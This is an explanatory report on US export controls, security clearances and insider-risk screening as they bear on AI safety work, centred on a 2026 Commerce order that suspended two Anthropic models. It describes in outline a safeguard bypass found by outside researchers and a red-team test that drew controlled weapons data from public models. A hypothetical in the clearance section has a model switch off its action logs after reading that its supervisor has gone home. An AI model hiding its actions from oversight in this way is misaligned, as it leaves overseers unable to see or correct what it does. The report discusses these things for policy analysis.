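| Jun, the Chinese interpretability researcher, a permanent employee on a work visa | No licence needed to see the weights | Licence needed if an answer contains technology controlled for China | Licence needed for any use |
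| A Chinese doctoral student visiting the company for three months | Licence needed to see the weights | Same as for Jun | Licence needed for any use |
| A Canadian customer in Toronto | No licence needed, since she never receives the weights | Licence needed if an answer contains technology controlled for Canada | Licence needed for any use |
| Mei, a Chinese citizen with a green card, working in San Francisco | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |

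### The weights rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the control list entry for weights, 4E091, in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS explained in the preamble that it controlled weights because developers often publish a model's basic design and supporting code, and competitors can sometimes reverse engineer them. Doing so may be much easier than training a new set of weights.

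The entry covers closed models whose training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations. BIS used computation as a rough measure of a model's capability. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was about double what the most advanced models of the time had used, so the entry covered no existing model when it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* adds that the count includes both pre-training and later training, so a company couldn't stay under the threshold by training a model in stages.

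Downloadable models are exempt, however large. If a company trains a downloadable model further and keeps the result to itself, BIS controls the result only if the further training uses more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations and more than a quarter of all the operations used to train the model. For example, if the total is 2 × 10^26 operations, a quarter is 5 × 10^25, so the company could do up to that much further training without bringing the weights under control.

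The threshold also rises as downloadable models improve. The entry excludes any closed model that took less computation to train than a developer would need to match the best downloadable model. If another company released a downloadable model as good as the one Jun's employer built, the employer's weights might stop being controlled without BIS doing anything.

The rule requires a licence to export covered weights anywhere in the world. A licence exception lets companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries and territories, including Britain, Canada and Japan, receive them if they meet standards for physical, digital and personnel security. BIS would review applications for companies based anywhere else with a presumption of denial.

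The rule treats staff more generously. It requires no licence for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of any nationality if their employer has its headquarters, or a parent company, in one of the listed countries. Jun could therefore study his company's weights, even though BIS would presumably refuse to let the company send them to Beijing. The exemption doesn't cover the visiting student and wouldn't cover many of the fellows and short-term outside evaluators who do safety research. It also applies only to the weights, so training code controlled under another entry could still need a licence.

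This matched earlier practice. A speaker on ChinaTalk said the Biden administration had exempted deemed exports from most of its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on American business.

### What became of the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. But withdrawing a published regulation requires another regulation, and a year later Commerce had not issued one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

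Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. BIS had earlier described it as a partial rescission of the 2025 rule, to be followed by a simpler framework. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the 2025 rule had still not been formally rescinded that summer, and that BIS planned to do so by the end of September.

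A company that ignores 4E091 is therefore relying on the government's promise not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could in theory pursue releases made while enforcement was suspended. The employee exemption removes most of this risk for permanent staff, but the risk remains for a company that lets a visiting foreign researcher work on covered weights.

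Commerce could have announced that it would enforce 4E091 again, although some commentary on the June 2026 order, including *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), treats the rule as already gone. Enforcing it would have done little to restrict who could use Anthropic's models, because customers never receive the weights and most of the company's foreign staff would presumably have been exempt.

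### When an answer is controlled technology

A foreign engineer without access to a model's weights can still learn from its outputs. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that these outputs can themselves be controlled. The EAR and the ITAR both define controlled information by its content, as information necessary to make or use certain items, regardless of who or what produced it. On this reading, a detailed schematic of a missile guidance system is controlled whether it comes from a model or an engineer.

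The institute tested whether this could happen, working with an ITAR expert who used to help the State Department decide which items the regulations cover. They asked public models from four American developers about several categories of weapons, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The institute calls this a proof of concept. It didn't build anything to check that the answers were right, and it has kept the categories secret so that nobody can copy the method.

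Published information is outside the EAR, and models learn largely from public text. Khawam and Schnabel argue that this exclusion doesn't necessarily cover a model's answers, because a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published. They add that an answer written for one user isn't published just because anyone could have asked the question. The ITAR exclusion is narrower, so some text from the open internet may be excluded from the EAR but not from the ITAR.

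If a model's answer counts as an export, Khawam and Schnabel think the exporter is usually the company that built and runs the model, because the company decides who gets access and what safeguards to install. Civil liability doesn't depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering.

The argument matters most for dangerous-capability testing, because testers try to get dangerous answers and may use an internal model that is more capable than the public version and has fewer safeguards. If a Chinese chemist at an AI company asks such a model about nerve agents and it answers with controlled information, the company may have made an export to China.

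Licensing fits this situation badly. The application has to name the technology in advance, and a tester doesn't know what the model will produce until she has read it. The company may not know which agency to ask, since the model's output could fall under the EAR or the ITAR, under which the policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that companies may have to keep some employees away from certain weapons evaluations while letting them use the model for other work.

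That could remove people with the right expertise from tests meant to prevent a catastrophe. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) warns that rules written to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from those weapons.

The legal argument follows the wording of the regulations closely. Its weak point is that a wrong answer may not be "necessary" for making anything, and a tester often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one without an experiment. When Khawam and Schnabel wrote, neither BIS nor the State Department had given authoritative guidance on the question.

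### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to find and fix flaws in software.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, required the company until further notice to get an individual licence before releasing either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person "wherever located". It explicitly included deemed exports and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports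 that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

This was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company that it needs a licence for a named item, without making a general rule. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They are usually meant to block a particular route to a dangerous user. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, had described a hypothetical case in which a foreign company plans to pass an American AI model to a buyer who might use it to develop a missile. BIS could require a licence for that deal even if the model was otherwise uncontrolled. The June letter, by contrast, covered every foreign person in the world.

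The procedure is also much quicker than getting a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). But an application to release the model to one employee might still have needed their review. If Anthropic had applied for its foreign staff that evening and BIS had worked at its average pace for 2025, the answers would have come in mid-August.

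Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the order covered the company's foreign employees as well as its customers. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, and foreign staff could presumably keep working with those.

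### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Other officials and reporters later gave part of the explanation. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein recounts that Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the export control as a last resort.

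Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that if one such finding justified a recall, no frontier company could release a new model. It also said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

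*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the test.

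Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment of the risks. He said this assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account makes the order harder to explain as a response to weak safeguards, though it doesn't prove that the centre opposed the order.

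None of these reasons concerned Anthropic's foreign employees. An American customer could have used the Amazon researchers' method as easily as a Chinese customer, and the engineers who built the model had little need for it to get past the safeguards. Because export law restricts access by nationality, the government also cut off foreign staff when it used that law to deal with a flaw in a product.

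### Two and a half weeks

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. Over the next two weeks the company worked with the government and Amazon on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

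On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to release Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

For the next four days, Jun's counterparts at Anthropic could use the version of the model with fewer safeguards but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the version with more. This makes little sense as a way to protect dangerous technology from the company's staff. It makes more sense if the government was mainly thinking about customers, since Fable 5 was the version on general sale.

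Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

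### What the ban did to safety work

Anthropic did not say in either of its two statements how many employees it had cut off or what happened to their projects, so the likely effects have to be inferred from what the order covered. For two weeks, a foreign interpretability researcher at the company could not lawfully study the weights of either model without a licence. A foreign engineer could not test attacks on Fable 5 while colleagues were building the classifier meant to stop those attacks. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

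Anthropic finished the fix within the two and a half weeks despite the ban. This is only weak evidence that the ban was harmless, because the company had a strong reason to move its available staff onto the task that would get its models back. If the ban did damage, it more likely damaged other projects, such as a study of how the new model behaves when its inputs suggest that it is not being monitored.

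Some estimates of the damage are too high because they count citizens and green-card holders, whom the letter did not cover. An article in Lawfare, for example, concludes that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at leading AI companies out of their own models, based on a figure of up to 70 percent for the foreign-born share of technical staff.

### Is remote use an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

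The second provision is an odd basis for a worldwide ban because it is tied to particular countries. Used this way, a rule about Chinese and Russian spies would require an Anthropic engineer from Norway to get a licence. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might well want a model that is good at hacking, but the firm knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

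The broader dispute is about whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, but a customer who types a question and gets an answer never sees the weights, the design or the code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software on somebody else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

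Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might answer. Commerce could point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If a rival can rebuild the model from its answers, access to the model starts to look like a release of the technology inside it.

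The essay finds this unconvincing because the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison with object code works well for foreigners inside the United States, but less well for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export.

Commerce could instead argue that the models' answers are controlled technology, as Khawam and Schnabel propose. It would then have to identify the controlled items that those answers help people make or use, but the letter listed none. The letter restricted the models as a whole, so it also covered harmless requests, such as a user in Toronto asking for help with a speech. To defend such a broad ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides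 disputed.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

The Harvard essay suggests Anthropic might have argued that the models counted as published and so fell outside the EAR. This defence looks weak because, although hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, nobody outside the company could download it.

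Employees who work directly with the weights are in a different legal position from customers. The essay concedes that access to weights probably is a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law. The legal case for the order was therefore strongest against the foreign researchers with the deepest access, who are also best placed to learn how the model works. A foreign employee who only sends questions to the model can make much the same arguments as a customer.

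### The lawsuit

No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it. The company argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers and that the models and their answers were "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected in sanctions law.

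Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's own lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case raised wider questions about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning or evidence. Those questions are still open. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and a customer's grievance largely disappears once service is restored. An employee who lost access for two weeks would face a similar difficulty in bringing a case.

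### After the order

Even before the letter, administration officials had floated going further by barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. Industry objected, and the executive order on AI that President Trump signed on June 2 left the idea out. That order set up a voluntary scheme under which companies may show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Three days later, a presidential memorandum offered companies help with vetting their staff, which suggests that the administration had not settled on excluding foreign employees.

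Since the June letter, the government has backed its requests for voluntary cooperation with the threat of export controls. At the July hearing a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the executive order. In October 2026 Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, threatened to use export controls again.

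Members of Congress from both parties have questioned how BIS works. A letter published on June 18 by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order a significant new use of export powers. At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation necessarily meant more security.

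BIS could replace such letters with a published rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and list them in an existing temporary control category for new technologies. Companies would then know in advance which models were covered, and BIS could include an exemption for permanent staff, as it did in 2025. An "is informed" letter has no such exemption unless one is specifically added, which took two weeks in June.

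Another order might also last longer. The shutdown in June affected American customers as much as foreign ones, which gave both sides a strong reason to settle quickly. While the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship. If AI companies learn to sort people by nationality, they could comply with the next order by cutting off only foreigners, including their own foreign researchers, and the government would face less pressure to lift it.

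## Security clearances and classified safety work

An export licence doesn't give anyone access to classified information. Even if BIS had licensed every foreign employee at Anthropic on the evening of June 12, none of them could have read a classified test question without a security clearance.

### How the government clears a person

Officials classify information by the harm its disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some intelligence work also requires approval for access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), and job notices write a Top Secret clearance with SCI access as TS/SCI. The Energy Department has its own Q and L clearances for nuclear weapons information.

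A private researcher can't apply for a security clearance alone, because the process usually starts with a government contract that involves classified work. The company holding the contract needs a facility clearance. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and officials check whether foreign owners could influence it. The company can put forward an employee only after these steps. A three-person non-profit that tests AI models without a government contract has no sponsor, however good its staff are. To find one, it would have to persuade an agency that it needs classified information without having seen that information.

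The employee fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any police record. Investigators check the answers against records and may interview people who know the employee. An adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance.

### What adjudicators weigh

Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which took effect in 2017. Five of them seem the most likely to matter for an AI safety researcher.

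| Guideline | What raises concern | What can ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad that a foreign government could use as leverage | Casual contact only, or much stronger ties to the United States |
| Foreign preference | Acting in another country's interest, or hiding a foreign passport | A second citizenship that comes only from birth or parentage |
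| Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, gambling losses or unexplained wealth | Debts caused by illness or job loss, with a repayment plan |
| Outside activities | Work for a foreign government, or for a group that publishes on defence or protected technology | Giving up the work, or showing that it creates no conflict |
| Use of information technology | Entering computer systems without permission | An old or minor incident, or a mistake the person quickly corrected |

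The other eight cover allegiance, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime and the handling of protected information. Adjudicators weigh the person's whole life and resolve any doubt in favour of national security, so they can deny clearance to someone who has done nothing wrong.

If Mei, the interpretability researcher with a green card, became an American citizen, she could in principle hold a clearance. But if her parents still lived in Shanghai, the adjudicator would have to consider whether China might pressure her through them. Under SEAD-4, that judgement includes China's record of targeting Americans for secrets, which Mei cannot change. If the adjudicator refused her a clearance, she could answer the written reasons and ask for a hearing.

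### Waiting times and continuous vetting

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports from a 2026 meeting with DCSA officials that a contractor's employee waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance. Opening the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. The average Top Secret wait is nearly four times the 2025 average for an export licence.

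The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, which covers spring 2026, gives a better figure for Top Secret investigations, 60 days, down from a peak of 157, but this excludes the slowest tenth of cases and the time before and after the investigation. GAO, the congressional auditor, also found errors in the government's timeliness statistics for 2024, some caused by a DCSA calculation mistake.

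The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers start their jobs on a preliminary decision, which relies on partial checks such as fingerprints. Only about half of agencies supplied data for this estimate. A new evaluator might still spend months on unclassified tasks, because starting a job doesn't in itself give access to classified material. Someone who already holds a clearance can move much faster, and transfers inside the Defense Department take about two days. A company in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to hire cleared people from defence and intelligence work, though they may know less about machine learning.

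The government keeps checking people after it grants them a clearance. Officials used to reinvestigate them every five years or so, but in the early 2020s they largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated searches of records produce alerts for security staff to review. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled with DCSA. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have no reliable timeline for resolving alerts, and that an open alert can stop a person from moving to a new project. The problem seems to be getting worse. According to the council's figures, the backlog of alerts needing further investigation tripled in one quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000.

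### Limited access for non-citizens

Under the rules for government contractors, a non-citizen can get a Limited Access Authorization only if they have a rare skill urgently needed for a specific contract and no suitable American is readily available. The authorization covers specified information up to the Secret level, but not intelligence information or nuclear weapons design data. A US official must also have decided that the information can be released to the person's own country.

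A British expert on computer security might meet these conditions. Mei almost certainly couldn't while she remained a Chinese citizen, however rare her skills, because the government would have to be willing to release the information to China. Even if it were, the exclusion of design data would keep her from working on nuclear weapons questions.

### Where safety testing is classified

Testing AI models for nuclear risks is the clearest case of safety work that requires a clearance, because much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous answer is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 and has tested Claude models in a classified setting.

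The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine. It wrote the list so that the company's technical staff could read it. The staff used it to build a classifier that, in a preliminary test on artificial conversations, caught about 95 percent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. The engineers could build this safeguard without learning the secrets behind it, but a list of topics to block is easier to share than an explanation of why a model behaves as it does.

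Cyber testing followed in June 2026, when Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", which developers may show the government before release under the order's voluntary scheme.

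The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that deceived its users but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets this as a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, towards security against outside threats.

Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't define that phrase, though the framework that agencies finished by the August 1 deadline may. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House refused to disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10. By then federal agencies faced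 a lawsuit over the framework, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. This would provide a second opinion, but the assessors would need clearances too, so an uncleared academic who suspected that the test measured the wrong thing still couldn't check.

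Some government tests of dangerous capabilities don't need this much secrecy. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI developed it with a government testing centre and used it to test about 30 frontier models. The best models got roughly 67 percent right. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but it can publish the results.

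### Staff at the government testing bodies

The centre that worked with Scale is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". In its job notices from before the change, the requirements vary by post.

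NIST required a cyber evaluator to hold a current TS/SCI clearance, saying the work needed immediate access to classified intelligence. People who were only eligible for a clearance couldn't apply. Candidates also needed experience in offensive hacking. NIST also required SCI access for a specialist in chemical and biological evaluations. It listed no clearance requirement for a research scientist studying how AI systems perform in businesses and agencies, but asked for a record of peer-reviewed research.

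Most permanent federal jobs are reserved for citizens, so a post that requires no clearance may still be closed to foreigners. One recruitment site marked NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* post "U.S. Citizen Only", though such labels are weak evidence of the official terms. Outsiders may have other routes, since NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits.

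The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has been more open to foreigners. In its 2024 and 2025 job advertisements, it encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet the civil service's usual nationality rules. Everyone needed a basic background check. The institute strongly preferred candidates who could pass a counter-terrorist check, and some posts required more vetting.

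British vetting puts more weight on residence than American vetting, under which a Chinese citizen can't get a clearance even after twenty years in California. British officials normally expect three years in Britain for a counter-terrorist check, five for the clearance that gives regular access to secret material, and ten for the highest level. A Chinese citizen who has lived in London for five years could therefore be considered for a post at the institute that involves secret material, although vetting officers may still refuse clearance and some posts are for British nationals only.

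### Government help with company vetting

The White House's June 5 memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and other threats. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence, joint testing and stronger data-centre security.

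This help could be valuable because the government has counterintelligence records that an ordinary employer can't search. But the memorandum doesn't specify which employees agencies would check, by what standard, or whether they would tell the company why they doubted someone. It also doesn't mention nationality. Such a check could in theory reassure the government about a Chinese engineer who could never get a clearance, but it could also give a company a reason to remove her without explanation.

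The deadline passed on October 3, 2026. The memorandum didn't require agencies to announce their partnerships, so a company could have received help with vetting without the public knowing. Officials could also have met the deadline by agreeing to share intelligence on threats without helping with vetting.

The same memorandum directed officials to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government to help with national security problems. If agencies sponsored clearances for its members, the reserve could bring independent safety researchers into classified testing. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell points out that the memorandum doesn't explain the terms, and asks whether companies that want government business will feel obliged to take part.

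### A classified finding and an uncleared colleague

Dana, a hypothetical American with a TS/SCI clearance, tests models at the company where Mei works. She runs an unreleased model through a classified cyber test that imitates a government network, including one of its real weaknesses. During the test, the model reads a message saying that its supervisor has gone home, then switches off the logs that record its actions. Mei studies this kind of behaviour and could probably find the cause.

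Dana can't show Mei the transcript, because it reveals the weakness in the network. Sharing the saved activations is also a problem, because someone might be able to reconstruct parts of the classified text from them. Retraining the model on the transcript could leave traces of the secret in its weights. The company might then have to treat the weights as classified, and Mei would lose access to the model she was supposed to fix.

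Dana could instead leave out the network and write only that the model disables logging when it believes nobody is supervising it. If the government's classification guidance leaves any doubt about this sentence, she can't clear it herself, so she sends it to an official for review. Once the official approves it, Mei builds an imitation network from public software and sends the model a similar message. If the model switches off the logs again, Mei can study its activations, retrain it and give it back to Dana, who repeats the classified test.

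If the model behaves well on the imitation network, the behaviour may depend on a detail that Mei left out. Dana may know which detail but be forbidden to name it, and Mei could try dozens of variations without finding it. A cleared engineer at the company could take over, if it has one with the right skills. An American colleague without a clearance would wait about eight months on average to get one, far longer than the 30 days that the government may have with the model before release. An agency head can authorise disclosure to an uncleared person in an emergency, but only to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A model that hides its actions in a test probably wouldn't qualify.

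If the colleague were Jun, who is on a work visa, removing the classified details wouldn't be enough. Export controls could still apply, so the company would also have to check whether what remained was technology controlled for China. The sentence about logging probably isn't controlled, but a step-by-step account of how the model attacked the network might be.

Dana could have avoided most of this if she had found the behaviour in one of the company's own tests. Outside nuclear weapons work, which has its own secrecy law, the government can generally classify only information it owns, produces or controls. A company that built its test from public information can usually show Mei the full transcript the same day. It therefore has good reason to use its own tests to look for hidden behaviour before putting a model through a classified test.

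## How AI companies screen for insider risk, and how well screening can work

Mei's green card exempts her from the deemed export rule, and Dana holds a clearance, but each also had to satisfy her employer before she could work on an unreleased model. Employers screen staff because an insider can reach things that an outside hacker would struggle to get. Two engineers at leading AI companies have recently faced criminal charges. A jury has convicted one, and the other is awaiting trial.

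### The Ding case

On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government). According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages of confidential information about AI for the benefit of China. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the documents concerned AI chip technology and that Ding wanted them for a start-up in China.

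Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019. He moved the documents to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. A background check in 2019 could not have found a theft that began three years later. Checks during his employment had a better chance, because he was secretly working with two companies based in China, as Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*.

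The 2024 indictment describes how he avoided notice. He copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. While he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he appeared to be at work. Google searched his network history only after it learned, later that month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. The search found the uploads, which Google had been recording for more than a year.

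### The Alfozan case

In the second case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room on September 30, 2026. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), cameras had shown him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it.

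*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives more detail from the complaint. Alfozan allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. On October 5, he allegedly went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, OpenAI's security staff allegedly found his unattended bag with a second recorder inside.

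By early December 2026 Alfozan faced one charge, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors had not charged him with economic espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported that investigators were considering an economic espionage charge in late October, but it reported no completed transfer of information to Saudi officials. Alfozan has not yet been tried and is presumed innocent.

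Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September. They say many of the recordings cover "what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting. His lawyer says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Both statements could be true, since a recording doesn't show what its maker meant to do with it.

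In October Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay bail of any amount. On November 24 the judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The next day prosecutors asked the court to send Alfozan back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was set for December 3. Jury selection is due to start on January 20.

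A hiring check would have found an impressive record. Alfozan's LinkedIn profile lists work at Meta and study at MIT and Berkeley. Prosecutors say he regularly discussed AI projects in Saudi Arabia with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they rely on private WhatsApp messages that an employer could not lawfully have read. His role as a partner in a Saudi venture capital firm would have been easier to discover. OpenAI may have known about it and seen nothing wrong, since many engineers invest on the side.

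### Nationality as a warning sign

Both men were foreign nationals, but so are many honest employees, which makes nationality a weak warning sign. Suppose an AI lab has 2,000 staff, 800 of them foreign nationals, and two of the 2,000 are spies. If both spies are foreign, a rule against employing foreigners would remove them along with 798 honest people. If one is American, the rule would remove 799 honest people and leave that spy in place.

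Two cases also can't show how much more likely a foreign employee is to steal than an American one. Prosecutors bring the cases that investigators find, and investigators probably look harder at people with foreign ties. Even a large difference would not help a lab much if any one person is very unlikely to steal, because a foreign employee ten times as likely to steal as an American would still almost certainly not do it.

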